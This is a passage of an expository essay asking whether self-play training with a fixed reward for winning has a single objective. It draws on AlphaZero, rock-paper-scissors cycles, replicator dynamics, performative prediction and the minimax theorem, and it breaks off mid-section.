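# Whether a fixed win-rate reward counts as a single training objective

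## Self-play, win rates and three meanings of "objective"

Self-play is a way of training a game-playing program by having it play against copies or earlier versions of itself. Programs trained this way have surpassed human experts at Go, chess, poker and several video games, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) recount in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*. In the simplest case, the designers reward the program only for winning and keep that reward the same throughout training. But as the program improves, so do the copies it faces, and a style of play that won most of its games early in training may lose most of them later. It is therefore unclear whether the program trains towards one objective throughout or a new one whenever its opponents change. Much of the difficulty is that people use the word "objective" for at least three different things.

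### Policies, rewards and opponents

A policy assigns a move, or a probability for each possible move, to every position that can arise in a game. In modern programs the policy is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from scores instead of worked examples. In a game, the scores come from a reward rule, a fixed mapping from the result to a number, such as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

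Chess and Go are zero-sum games, which means that one side's gain is the other side's loss. Payoffs of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss add up to one, but subtracting a half from each makes them add up to zero without changing which policy does better. Both games are also symmetric once the players take turns moving first, since each side then has the same policies to choose from.

A familiar example of self-play is DeepMind's AlphaZero. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) started with random network parameters and gave the program the rules of the game but no human games to learn from. AlphaZero chooses the moves for both players. Before each move, it searches possible continuations from the current position, favouring moves that its network rates highly, and produces a probability for each move. Each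 finished game is scored +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The program then adjusts its network to bring the network's forecast of the result closer to the actual result, and its move probabilities closer to those the search produced. The updated network plays the next games.

In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion program of the time, after about four hours of training, and the finished version lost none of the 100 games in their match. The same algorithm also learned Go and shogi (Japanese chess), but with a separate network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well. Training therefore produces a policy for only one game.

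AlphaZero's chess games were scored the same way throughout training, but the result of each game also depended on the opponent, which was always the newest network. In its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, the best player so far generated the training games, and a newly trained player replaced it only after winning 55% of the games between them. Neither program's Go games could end in a draw, so both learned Go under effectively the same reward rule but against different opponents.

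The opponent pool is the set of opponents a policy meets in training, together with how often it meets each one. AlphaZero's pool has one member, which changes with every update. Other methods keep a library of past policies and draw opponents from it. Zhang and colleagues build their general description of self-play around such a library. In each round, a new policy trains against opponents drawn from the library and then joins it, and the program recalculates how often to draw each member. The environment appears to each learner to change even when the rules stay the same, because the other players are part of it.

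A policy's win rate is its probability of winning, averaged over a stated opponent pool. Write *v* for the policy, *w* for an opponent and μ(*w*) for the share of games that *v* plays against *w*. Then

W(*v*; μ) = Σ μ(*w*) · P(*v* beats *w*),

where the sum runs over all the opponents in the pool. Suppose that *v* beats one opponent 60% of the time and another 20% of the time. If three quarters of its games are against the weaker opponent, its win rate is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2, or 50%. If three quarters are against the stronger one, the figure falls to 30%. The policy is the same in both cases, and so is the reward rule. Where draws are possible, counting each as half a win keeps the formula usable, and AlphaZero's scale from −1 to +1 then ranks policies in the same order, since the expected result is simply 2W − 1.

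In the purest form of self-play, a policy plays against an exact copy of itself. By the formula, its win rate is 50%, whether it moves at random or plays better than any human. How, then, can training for a higher win rate improve it?

The answer is that training holds the copy still while it varies the learner. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, write the steps out. They describe a game as a function of two policies,

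φ(*v*, *w*) = P(*v* beats *w*) − ½,

which is positive when *v* has the upper hand, negative when *w* has it, and zero when they are level. Fixing the opponent *w* leaves a function of *v* alone, and that is something an ordinary learning algorithm can try to raise. At each step of self-play the fixed opponent is the current policy. The algorithm looks for a new policy that scores above zero against it. That new policy then becomes the opponent, the score drops back to zero, and the search starts again.

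Because the score keeps resetting, it is no use as a record of progress. For that, Silver and colleagues ran separate evaluation games between different players and computed Elo ratings from the results. (Elo is the rating scale familiar from competitive chess, on which a larger gap between two players means a better chance for the higher-rated one.)

### Success that depends on the other players

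Biologists call a similar situation frequency-dependent selection, which is natural selection in which a type's fitness depends on how common other types are. Fitness, at its simplest, is the number of offspring an individual leaves.

Some bacteria make a toxin that kills their competitors, along with an antidote that protects them from it. Making either one takes energy. While the toxin-makers are rare, they do well because the toxin kills the bacteria around them. Once they have taken over, every survivor is immune and the toxin is wasted, so bacteria that make only the antidote do better. When these become the great majority, there is so little toxin that the antidote is wasted too, and bacteria that make neither take over. They have no protection, so bacteria that make both do better again. This cycle can continue while the climate and food supply stay the same, because which type does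 best depends on the mix of bacteria.

The example comes from a textbook on evolution, and Kaj Sotala's essay *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023) uses it to answer a well-known argument about artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), published on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's site, argues that natural selection optimised our ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, success in passing on one's genes, including through relatives) "and nothing else", yet humans do not pursue that goal and have invented contraception. If so, training an AI on an exact criterion would not ensure that the AI pursues it. Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, gave a version about food on the Clearer Thinking podcast, in which he said that a taste for sugar and fat once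 led people to eat healthily and now leads them to Oreos. Sotala replies that evolution never had a single target. It favoured pale moths, then dark ones when soot blackened the cities, then pale ones again. People who train an AI to classify pictures, by contrast, keep the criterion constant.

A commenter under the essay raised self-play as a possible counterexample to that contrast. AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, might at first favour a tactic because it works against weak networks, the commenter pointed out, and later abandon it because every opponent has learned the defence. Sotala answered that the reward is still for winning at Go and that only the strategies differ. In his view, the bacteria resemble a program rewarded first for winning, then for losing, then for winning again. The commenter was not persuaded, and replied that a winning position looks very different depending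 on the opponent's tactics, much as survival looks different depending on the hazards nearby.

The two hardly disagree about what happens in training. Both accept that the reward for winning stays fixed while the tactics that earn it change. They disagree about which of these facts should determine whether the objective has changed.

### Three things called the objective

One possible meaning of "objective" is the reward rule itself, which takes a finished game and returns a number. AlphaZero's rule can score a game between two beginners or two champions without any information about who they were or how they played. This objective is the easiest of the three to inspect, because a programmer can write the rule in a line of code and see that nobody has edited it.

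Another candidate is the current objective, the win rate against the opponent pool at one moment of training. If μₜ is the pool at time *t*, the current objective is W(*v*; μₜ). It scores a policy rather than a game, and it depends on both the reward rule and the opponents, so it is defined only once the pool is specified. In many ordinary machine-learning tasks, the distinction between the reward rule and the current objective makes little practical difference. A program that learns to label a fixed collection of photographs faces the same photographs however well it does, so if the scoring rule is constant, the current objective is too. In self-play, the opponents are made from the learner, so the current objective can change as the learner does, even under a fixed reward rule.

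People also use "objective" to mean a standard of success defined over all possible opponents, including those that never appear in training. "Play chess well" is an informal example. To make such a standard exact, one must decide how to combine results against different opponents. One way is to average over every possible policy, which requires a choice of weights. If all networks count equally, most of the weight may fall on networks that play terribly, and a policy could then have a high average without playing well against good opponents. Another way is to judge a policy by its result against whichever opponent does best against it. These standards can rank two policies differently, although each stays the same throughout training.

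Balduzzi and colleagues had this third sense in mind when they wrote of games with rock-paper-scissors patterns, "we want agents to increase in strength, but against whom is unclear." The reward rule was clear, and so was the win rate against any particular opponent, but they lacked a standard for calling one policy stronger than another overall.

An invented game with three policies, A, B and C, illustrates all three senses of "objective". A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time, and A and C split their games evenly. The reward is always 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and there are no draws. Each figure in the table is the probability that the row policy beats the column policy.

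| Policy | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| B | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| C | 50% | 20% | 50% |

The figures on the diagonal are 50% because each policy is playing a copy of itself. Figures that mirror each other across the diagonal add up to 100% because whenever one side wins, the other loses. The table describes the game completely, but it doesn't specify how often each policy plays the others. The opponent pool determines that, and during self-play it may put all its weight on A at one time and on C at another.

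There are three positions on what the objective of training in such a game is. The first is that it is the reward rule, so a program rewarded only for winning has a single objective as long as that rule stands, whoever its opponents are. The second is that it is the win rate against current opponents, so the objective changes when a change in the opponent pool changes how policies score. The third is that it is the game's equilibrium, a policy or random mixture of policies that no opponent beats on average, which depends on the game as a whole and not on the opponents used in training.

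## The view that the reward rule makes the objective one

On this view, the reward rule defines the objective of self-play, so the objective stays the same as long as the rule does. AlphaZero's training scored a win as +1 from the first game to the last, and the view's proponents treat everything that changed in between as part of the circumstances in which the program played. They see it as similar to a chess player who prepares a new opening for a new rival but still aims to win.

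### Opponents as part of the environment

The formal language of reinforcement learning fits this view. A textbook chapter, *Chapter 13 Reinforcement Learning*, describes a learner that acts in an environment, observes its state, receives rewards and aims to accumulate as much reward as it can. Mathematical descriptions of such a task list its parts separately. A transition function gives the chance that an action in one state leads to another state, and a reward function gives the number that the learner receives. An opponent's replies affect which positions arise after a move, so they seem to belong with the transitions. The reward function scores the result, and it stays the same when the opponent changes.

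*Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows how to absorb opponents into the environment when their policies stay fixed. Let *s* be the position, *a* the learner's move and *o* the opponent's move, and let π(*o* | *s*) be the probability that the opponent plays *o* in that position. If T(*s*, *a*, *o*, *s′*) is the chance that the two moves together lead to position *s′*, then

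T̄(*s*, *a*, *s′*) = Σ π(*o* | *s*) · T(*s*, *a*, *o*, *s′*),

summed over the opponent's possible moves, is the transition function of an ordinary one-player task. The opponent is now a source of chance events, like a shuffled deck of cards, and standard learning methods need no special provision for it. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) reaches the same conclusion for opponents that choose their moves at random, so long as they do not learn.

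The 2016 paper complicates this, because it redefines the rewards along with the transitions. Take rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Throwing paper earns 1 against an opponent who always throws rock, and 0 against one who always throws scissors. If "reward function" means the average reward for a move, it depends on the opponent. The survey *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) accordingly states that both the transitions and the rewards change, from each learner's point of view, as the others learn. In its example, one player favours paper until the other learns to throw scissors, which gives the first a reason to change.

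A defender of the rule-based view can answer by attaching rewards to results instead of moves. Paper beats rock, and checkmate is a loss for the mated side, no matter who is playing. If the reward is a function of the finished game, it is the same against every opponent, and only the probability of each outcome varies with the opponent. This works for any game scored only on its result. However, the separation between reward and opponents depends partly on how one chooses to formulate the task.

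Opponents that learn cause a more practical problem. Most reinforcement learning algorithms assume an environment whose transitions and rewards stay the same, since the proofs that they converge (settle on a solution) need that assumption. *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a review, points out that the assumption fails when several agents learn at once, and that some algorithms simply ignore this and treat the other agents as environment anyway. A defender can accept all of it. Without the guarantee, training may never settle on a good policy, but a delivery firm whose roads keep closing still aims to deliver its parcels. (In self-play the roads close because of where the firm drove yesterday, a difference that critics of the view consider decisive.)

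The broadest published claim related to this view is in *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), co-written by David Silver, the first author of the AlphaZero paper. It proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. The hypothesis covers reward in general, including a reward for winning. Much as a defender of the fixed rule would, it treats the reward as supplying the goal and the environment as determining which abilities a learner needs to reach it. Other agents are part of that environment and, like other things in it, may respond to what the learner did earlier. A learner that can anticipate and influence other agents will usually collect more reward, so on this account social intelligence needs no objective of its own.

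The article also argues for maximising reward rather than seeking an equilibrium. First, a learner that maximises reward can exploit its opponents' mistakes, whereas an equilibrium policy is designed for opponents who make none. Second, the highest attainable reward is a single number, while a game that is not zero-sum may have several equilibria with different payoffs. This second reason matters little in chess or Go, because all the equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give the same expected result. The highest attainable reward is also not a single number until someone specifies how the other agents behave. If a tie counts as half a win, the best possible win rate at rock-paper-scissors is 100% against an opponent who always throws rock and 50% against one who throws at random.

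### One plan for every opponent

An aim can stay fixed while the best strategy for it keeps changing. Collecting the best replies into a single plan shows this. In the invented game, where A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and A and C are level, the plan is "against A or B, play A; against C, play B". It wins 50%, 80% and 80% of its games against A, B and C respectively, and none of the three policies does better against any of them. The plan stays the same whichever opponent it faces, though the opponent determines which part applies.

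A commenter under Sotala's essay on genetic fitness argued that when animals move from a cold place to a warm one, one could equally well say that selection switches from favouring long coats to favouring short ones, or that it favoured "if cold, long fur, otherwise short fur" the entire time. Some animals do have coats that work this way. But the commenter also noted that a species that spends long enough in the cold loses its adaptations to heat, and that an AI trained on one task and then another tends to get worse at the first, because complexity is limited and takes resources to maintain.

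The same limit applies to self-play. The full plan has an entry for every possible opponent, but training exercises only the entries for opponents in the pool, and a network may lose the others. Following the plan also requires identifying the opponent. In a single round of rock-paper-scissors, a player has no earlier moves to observe. A chess policy can answer an unfamiliar opening but may have no way to tell who is playing. *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that players may disguise their strategy early, and that they often play more defensively when ahead and more aggressively when behind.

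These are practical obstacles, and a defender could say that the plan describes the aim even if no network can carry it out. A more serious problem is that if writing a plan with conditions were enough to establish a single objective, no objective could ever change. For example, a program might be rewarded for winning in the first week of training and for losing in the second, but "in week one, win; in week two, lose" is also a single plan that never changes.

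The defender needs a reason why the entries in the chess plan belong together and the entries in the win-then-lose plan do not. The fixed rule supplies one. The rule "a win counts 1 and a loss 0" and a description of the opponent are enough to work out every entry in the chess plan, but no constant scoring of results yields both halves of the win-then-lose plan. The conditional chess plan therefore shows that changing tactics need not mean a changing aim, but the claim that there is only one aim depends on the rule staying constant.

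### AlphaGo, AlphaZero and the reward for winning

Sotala relied on that constancy when he replied to the commenter who raised AlphaGo in the discussion under *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*. He argued that the program's rewards consistently shape its "mind" towards one particular goal, a board on which it has won. He also doubted that winning positions look so different, writing that AlphaGo has more territory than the other player in all of them, even if the route there differs.

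Sotala and the commenter both expected AlphaGo to have many separate tendencies, each suited to a certain kind of situation, rather than to reason from an abstract drive to win. Sotala maintained only that training would push those tendencies in a consistent direction, towards victory.

He is right about finished games, since AlphaGo never earns a reward for losing. The claim is less secure for a single tendency. If a tactic works only against weak networks, as in the commenter's example, training will first strengthen the habit of using it and later weaken it, for the same reason in both periods.

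Another commenter drew attention to how the push works in REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm. In simplified form, each update is

change in θ = α · G · ∇ log π(*a* | *s*),

where θ stands for the network's parameters, α is a small constant that sets the general size of the steps, and G is the reward that followed the move. The last term is the direction in which to adjust the parameters so that move *a* becomes more likely in position *s*. If a win counts +1 and a loss −1, moves from won games become more likely and moves from lost games less likely. The commenter concluded that reward measures the strength of an update, and that the record of what training actually reinforced explains more about the resulting system than an abstract "true goal" does.

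REINFORCE fits poorly with the view that the rule alone is the objective. The rule determines the sign and size of the return G, but the moves available to reinforce depend on the games played, which depend partly on the opponents. AlphaZero fits the view better because it uses the rule to choose moves as well as to learn. When its search reaches a finished game, it scores that game by the rules of chess or Go. Elsewhere it relies on the network's forecast of the result.

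AlphaZero came up again in a discussion under another essay, *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*. One participant held that a reward function is by nature a proxy for something more complicated that its designers want. Another offered AlphaZero as a counterexample, arguing that its reward function is just "did you win the game or not?" and that winning is "a complete and perfect description" of what DeepMind's programmers wanted. The first participant conceded the point for games, where the environment itself provides the result, but thought this case uninteresting because with robots or self-driving cars, much of the difficulty is designing a reward that captures what people want.

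That exchange was about proxies and did not address whether self-play has one objective or many. It does help the rule-based view, because it removes one reason to look for a further objective behind the reward. But a win is always against a particular opponent. AlphaZero's programmers were presumably not after wins against its latest copy, and they tested it against Stockfish, which played no part in its training. Winning may therefore be all that success in a game means without fully describing the player they hoped to get.

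### What a fixed rule can rank

The reward rule affects which policy ranks higher. In Go, the player with the higher final score wins, whatever the margin. Pasqualini, Amato and colleagues (2022), in *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games*, observe that AlphaZero may play moves that are poor for its score, because every winning final position counts the same. Suppose that, against one fixed opponent, policy P wins 60% of its games by 1 point and loses the rest by 30, while policy Q wins half its games by 20 points and loses half by 5. A reward for winning favours P, by 60% to 50%. A reward equal to the points margin favours Q, which averages +7.5 points a game against −11.4 for P. The opponent is the same in both comparisons, so the change of rule reverses the ranking.

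Changing the opponents can also reverse a ranking. In the game with A, B and C, B has the lowest win rate when the pool contains only A, at 20%, while A and C each win 50%. When the pool contains only C, B has the highest win rate, at 80%, and the other two still win 50%. The reward is 1 for a win in both pools, so that rule alone doesn't determine whether A or B is better.

Some policies can be compared without specifying the pool of opponents. A does at least as well as C against each of the three opponents, so no mixture of them can give C a higher win rate. Likewise, a policy that resigns on the first move can never have a higher win rate than one that plays on. The reward rule and the game determine these comparisons, but not those in which each policy does better against some opponent.

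A defender can reply that single-agent rewards also rank policies only once the environment is specified. If a robot earns 1 for getting out of a maze within a minute and 0 otherwise, whether it should follow the left-hand or right-hand wall depends on the maze. Nobody infers from this that the robot's training lacks an objective, so it seems unfair to require a reward for winning to rank policies without any opponents.

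The reply shows that self-play is not unusual in needing something besides the rule. But if a reward never ranks policies on its own, then in the maze too, the reward and the maze together make one policy better than another. People can call the reward "the objective" without confusion because the maze usually stays the same. Suppose someone rebuilt it every night to block the route that had worked the day before. The reward for getting out would be the same each morning, and in that sense the robot's task would be too. But yesterday's best policy might be today's worst, and nobody could decide which of two policies to keep without knowing which maze it would have to run.

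## The view that the opponents set the objective

In self-play, the learner changes its own task because its newest policy becomes the next opponent. That opponent may be able to defend against a plan that won before. On the second view, the objective is therefore the win rate against the current opponents, and it can change whenever they do.

### A separate objective for each opponent

Balduzzi and colleagues give this view its mathematical form. They take the function φ(*v*, *w*), the chance that *v* beats *w* minus a half, and apply an operation known as currying, which turns a function of two inputs into a function of one input whose output is another function. Here the input is an opponent *w*, and the output is

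φ(•, *w*),

where the dot marks the empty place for the learner's policy. This is the score that self-play tries to raise while it holds the opponent still, and a different opponent gives a different function.

In the invented game, each of the table's three columns is one such objective, and each gives a different ranking of policies A, B and C.

A pool of several opponents gives a weighted average of these functions, since

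W(*v*; μ) = ½ + Σ μ(*w*) · φ(*v*, *w*).

Balduzzi and colleagues call the set of all such averages the game's "gamescape." In games where a single rating explains every result, the gamescape reduces to one landscape, and the choice of opponent does not affect which policy is best.

Their description of self-play uses an "oracle", which can be any training method that takes a policy and an objective and returns a policy with a higher score, if it can find one. Training against a fixed opponent *w* repeats the step

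*v*ₜ₊₁ = oracle(*v*ₜ, φ(•, *w*)),

while self-play repeats

*v*ₜ₊₁ = oracle(*v*ₜ, φ(•, *v*ₜ)).

The only difference is that the current policy replaces *w*, so each round has its own objective. This is why they say that self-play "poses and masters a sequence of objectives, rather than optimizing a pre-specified objective".

Mastering each objective in turn need not produce a better player. Suppose that self-play starts with a policy that always throws rock. The oracle returns paper, which beats rock. Paper becomes the next opponent, so the oracle returns scissors, and then rock to beat scissors. Every new policy beats the one before it in every game, yet after three rounds the program is back where it began, and further training repeats the cycle. As Balduzzi and colleagues point out, self-play relies on the assumption that a policy which beats its immediate predecessor also beats the earlier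 ones. That assumption fails in this game because scissors beats paper but loses to rock.

One might blame the large jumps between only three choices. Balduzzi and colleagues' "disc game" removes them. Each policy is a point in a disc, with coordinates (*v*₁, *v*₂), and

φ(*v*, *w*) = *v*₁*w*₂ − *v*₂*w*₁.

The score against *w* rises fastest in the direction (*w*₂, −*w*₁), which is the opponent's position turned clockwise by a right angle. In self-play the opponent has the same position as the learner, so the learner always moves at right angles to the line joining it to the centre. If its steps are very small, it travels round a circle. Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues (2025), in *Disc Game Dynamics*, solve the equations and find this motion, at a constant speed. The learner always moves in the best direction against its current opponent, but it never gets closer to the centre, which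 is the only policy that ties with every opponent.

A sequence of objectives can also end. In the game with A, B and C, self-play that starts from C moves to B, which beats C 80% of the time, and then to A, which beats B 80% of the time. It stops there because no policy beats A more than half the time. A does at least as well as C against every opponent. Self-play can therefore succeed even if opponents set the objective, but its success depends on how the successive objectives are related.

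### A ranking that changes under one rule

The best policy can also change when all three opponents stay in the pool and only their shares vary. If A, B and C each make up a third of the pool, A's win rate is 60%, the average of 50%, 80% and 50%. If C's share rises to 60% and the other two fall to 20% each, A's win rate drops to 56% (0.2 × 50% + 0.2 × 80% + 0.6 × 50%), and B overtakes A. The table gives the win rates for these two pools and for one in which A is the most common opponent.

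| Opponent pool | A's win rate | B's win rate | C's win rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One third each | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| 20% A, 20% B, 60% C | 56% | 62% | 44% |
| 60% A, 20% B, 20% C | 56% | 38% | 44% |

A designer who could keep only one policy would keep A in the first case and B in the second, even though the same line of code scores a win as 1 in both.

This view needs a standard for how much the pool must change before the objective counts as a new one. If any change in the scores is enough, the objective changes almost constantly, as it would even in ordinary machine learning, where a program usually trains on a different small sample of its data at each step. A stricter standard is that the ranking must change. In this game, B overtakes A only when C makes up more than half the pool, and C overtakes B only when A makes up more than half. Otherwise the pool can vary a good deal while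 the order remains A, B, C. The stricter standard makes the view more interesting, because whether self-play has one objective or many then depends on the game and the course of training.

The pool's average win rate against itself does not reveal any of this, because it is always 50%. When one member wins a game against another, the other loses it, and the average counts both results equally. The average therefore stays the same whatever the members' skill or their shares of the pool. With equal shares, it is the average of 60%, 50% and 40%, which is 50%. In the pool dominated by C, it is 0.2 × 56% + 0.2 × 62% + 0.6 × 44% = 50%.

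Self-play therefore cannot raise the win rate of the population as a whole, which rules out an otherwise natural argument for a single objective. An individual policy can do better than the others in the pool, and training can make policies like it more common. But those policies also become more common as opponents, so the average win rate stays the same.

### A Go tactic that stops working

The commenter's Go tactic, which helps only until the pool learns the defence, has the same structure. Suppose, for illustration, that a policy using the tactic wins 70% of its games against opponents who lack the defence and 40% against those who know it, and that without the tactic it wins 50% against both. If *d* is the share of the pool that knows the defence, the tactic gives a win rate of 0.7 − 0.3*d*. Using it raises the win rate by 20 points when *d* is zero. It still helps when half the pool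 knows the defence, makes no difference at two thirds, and lowers the win rate by 10 points once everybody knows it.

Sotala objected that a real change of objective would be more like rewarding the program first for winning and then for losing. New opponents and a reversed reward affect this one tactic in the same way during training, since it used to raise the expected reward and now lowers it. But a reversed reward would reverse every comparison between policies, whereas new opponents can reverse only some. For example, resigning on the first move would become an excellent policy if the designers began to reward losses, but no change in the pool of opponents can make it better than playing on.

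Once the defence has spread, its future depends on whether it weakens play in the rest of the game. If it doesn't, policies gain nothing by dropping it. Training can then build on it, and later players should beat both the early networks and each other's old tricks. But if the defence requires a slower opening, policies that skip it will win more often once nobody tries the tactic any more. When enough policies skip it, the tactic will work again. Bacteria go through a similar cycle when they lose a burdensome antidote after the toxin becomes rare. The reward for winning is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from it whether the Go program is accumulating skill or cycling through the same strategies.

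### Populations that keep returning

Evolutionary game theory, which studies populations whose members' success depends on one another, has an exact model of such cycles. The replicator equation makes each type grow or shrink in proportion to its advantage over the population average. For win rates it takes the form

rate of change of μ(*v*) = μ(*v*) · (W(*v*; μ) − ½),

up to a constant that sets the speed. The average is always a half, so any type that wins more than half its games becomes more common.

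In a population that is 60% rock, 20% paper and 20% scissors, rock's win rate is 50%, paper's is 70% and scissors' is 30%, counting ties as half a win. Paper spreads at the expense of scissors. Rock then starts to lose more often than it wins and declines, and scissors later spreads because paper is so common. In this model, the product of the three shares never changes, so the population can't settle at equal shares, where the product would be larger, or lose any of the three types, which would make the product zero. Paper eventually reaches 60% with the others at 20%, then scissors does, then rock again.

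Boone and Piliouras (2019) show in *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann* that if a zero-sum game has an equilibrium in which every type has a positive share, almost every starting population returns arbitrarily close to where it began, infinitely often. This is called Poincaré recurrence. If there is no such equilibrium, the types that appear in none of the game's equilibria die out. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues extend the recurrence result to games with a continuous range of types, provided that a finite sum of disc games can represent the payoffs.

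They derive what they call a "No Objective" lemma from recurrence. When the population returns almost to its starting point, any measure that varies smoothly with the shares, such as skill or diversity, must return almost to its starting value. It could not do so if it had been rising all along, so the only such measure that never falls is one that never changes. The lemma also rules out a measure that sometimes falls but whose worst future value keeps improving. This is stronger than the observation that the win rate against current opponents keeps changing, because it rules out every smooth substitute that someone might propose as the hidden objective of the process.

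It also has strict conditions. Types in the model reproduce but never mutate into new ones, whereas training a network creates new policies. The model also runs in continuous time, but training proceeds in separate steps. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues note that in a step-by-step simulation the replicator dynamic drifts away from the equilibrium instead of circling it at a constant distance. Most importantly, the game must have an equilibrium that includes every type.

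The game with A, B and C has none. A wins at least half its games against every opponent, and B appears in no equilibrium, so B must die out. Suppose the population starts with 20% A, 20% B and 60% C. B has the highest win rate in this pool, so it spreads at first, to about 31%. But A beats B easily, so A spreads too, while C shrinks. Once A outnumbers C, B starts to decline. The population approaches about 86% A and 14% C, which split their games evenly.

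Throughout this process, A's share rises. It is therefore a smooth measure of the population that always increases, so the lemma does not apply, even though success depends on what is common, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. This limits a broader claim by Lechon-Alonso and colleagues that a population under frequency-dependent selection optimises no fixed objective, because the objective changes along with the population. The claim is true of the win rate against the current population. It holds for every possible measure of progress only under the recurrence conditions, and Lechon-Alonso and colleagues themselves describe exceptions, such as games in which a rating determines every result.

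Recurrence can occur even when the rule changes. *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* (2020) proves this for a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the payoffs evolve along with the players. Because a population can circle whether the payoffs are constant or changing, it is hard to treat a fixed rule as evidence that training is heading anywhere.

### An environment that depends on the learner

In self-play the opponents change because the learner does, whereas the weather, for example, doesn't change because a robot has learned to walk in it. A defender of the fixed rule can repeat here that every reward depends on an environment, as the robot's does on its maze, but this difference remains. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) provides a way to state it exactly. The paper studies predictions that influence what they predict. For example, a bank that judges an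 applicant likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The loss, meaning the penalty for a wrong prediction, stays the same, but the data change because they depend on the model that the bank uses.

Write θ for the model's parameters, ℓ for the loss and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using the model. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two quantities. The *performative risk* of a model is its average loss on the data that it brings about itself:

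PR(θ) = average of ℓ(*z*; θ), with *z* drawn from D(θ).

The *decoupled performative risk* lets one model produce the data while another makes the predictions:

DPR(θ, θ′) = average of ℓ(*z*; θ′), with *z* drawn from D(θ).

If D(θ) is the same for every θ, this is ordinary machine learning on a fixed distribution. If the data change over time for outside reasons, this is called concept drift. In the performative case, D is a fixed function of the model, so using the same model twice produces the same distribution. If the learner stopped changing, the data would stop changing too, whereas under concept drift they could keep changing.

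Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a biased coin. A feature X is either +1 or −1. The model forecasts heads with probability ½ + θX, but the forecast also influences the coin, whose true probability of heads is ½ + μX + εθX. Here μ sets the coin's original bias and ε is the strength of the forecast's influence. If both are 0.2, a model that starts with θ = 0 and repeatedly retrains on the resulting data moves to 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and settles at 0.25. Its forecasts then match the coin, so retraining changes nothing, and Perdomo and colleagues call the model performatively stable. Yet the model with the lowest performative risk has θ = ⅓. Its forecasts are too confident, but they push the coin so far towards one side that the average squared error is about 0.183, compared with 0.1875 for the stable model. Minimizing loss on the current data is therefore a different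 objective from minimizing loss on the data the model creates, even though the loss function is the same.

Self-play against the latest copy fits this framework. Let the data point *z* be the opponent, let D(θ) always produce the policy θ itself, and let the loss be the probability of losing. The decoupled risk DPR(θ, θ′) is then the chance that a new policy θ′ loses to the current policy θ. Lowering it is the task that currying creates, and repeating the process is self-play. A stable policy is one that no other policy beats more than half the time, as with A in the invented game. (With a library of past opponents the fit is looser, because the pool then depends on the history of training as well as on the newest policy.)

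The framework also helps to explain why self-play can fail to settle. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved upwards like a bowl) and small changes in the model do not shift the data too much. If any one of these conditions is missing, retraining can fail to converge. In the disc game, the score against a fixed opponent has no curvature, so the guarantee does not apply, and the policy goes round in a circle. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives another route to stability, for any learning algorithm whose average regret shrinks to zero. Regret is the amount by which the best fixed choice would have outperformed the algorithm in hindsight. But the replicator equation has this no-regret property and still circles in rock-paper-scissors. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues explain that in zero-sum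 games, the convergence guarantee applies to the average over a run, not to the population at any one time.

Even a method that converges can fail. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a prediction problem in which methods that look for stable models converge to the one with the highest possible performative risk. That cannot happen in self-play, because every policy has the same performative risk, a 50% chance of losing to its own copy.

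A defender of the fixed rule could still keep the task constant throughout training by enlarging the environment to include how opponents arise from the learner, but the enlarged task would give no reason to prefer any policy to any other. This defence draws on an observation by Perdomo and colleagues that a performative problem can be restated as a reinforcement learning problem, though they think that doing so hides much of what makes it tractable. The reward and the environment would both be fixed, because the rule "your opponent is your own copy" never changes, but every policy would get the same score.

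## The view that the game's equilibrium is the objective

On the third view, a policy is judged by how it fares against its most dangerous opponent. Policies differ greatly by this measure, even though every policy ties with its own copy. In a two-player zero-sum game, a policy succeeds if no opponent can beat it on average. This standard depends only on the game, not on a particular opponent pool, so it stays the same throughout training.

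### The minimax theorem and exploitability

Such a standard would be of little use if no policy could meet it. In rock-paper-scissors no single throw does, because each one loses to another. But John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the difficulty disappears if players may choose at random. Let *p* and *q* be mixtures of policies, and let φ(*p*, *q*) be the average of φ(*v*, *w*) when one player draws *v* from *p* and the other draws *w* from *q*. For any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many policies, the minimax theorem is

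max over *p* of [min over *q* of φ(*p*, *q*)] = min over *q* of [max over *p* of φ(*p*, *q*)].

On the left, the first player commits to a mixture and the second picks the most damaging reply. On the right, the second player commits first. Moving last is usually an advantage, but by the theorem it gives none once both players can mix. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who announces "rock" loses every game, but announcing "one of the three, at random" gives the opponent nothing to exploit.

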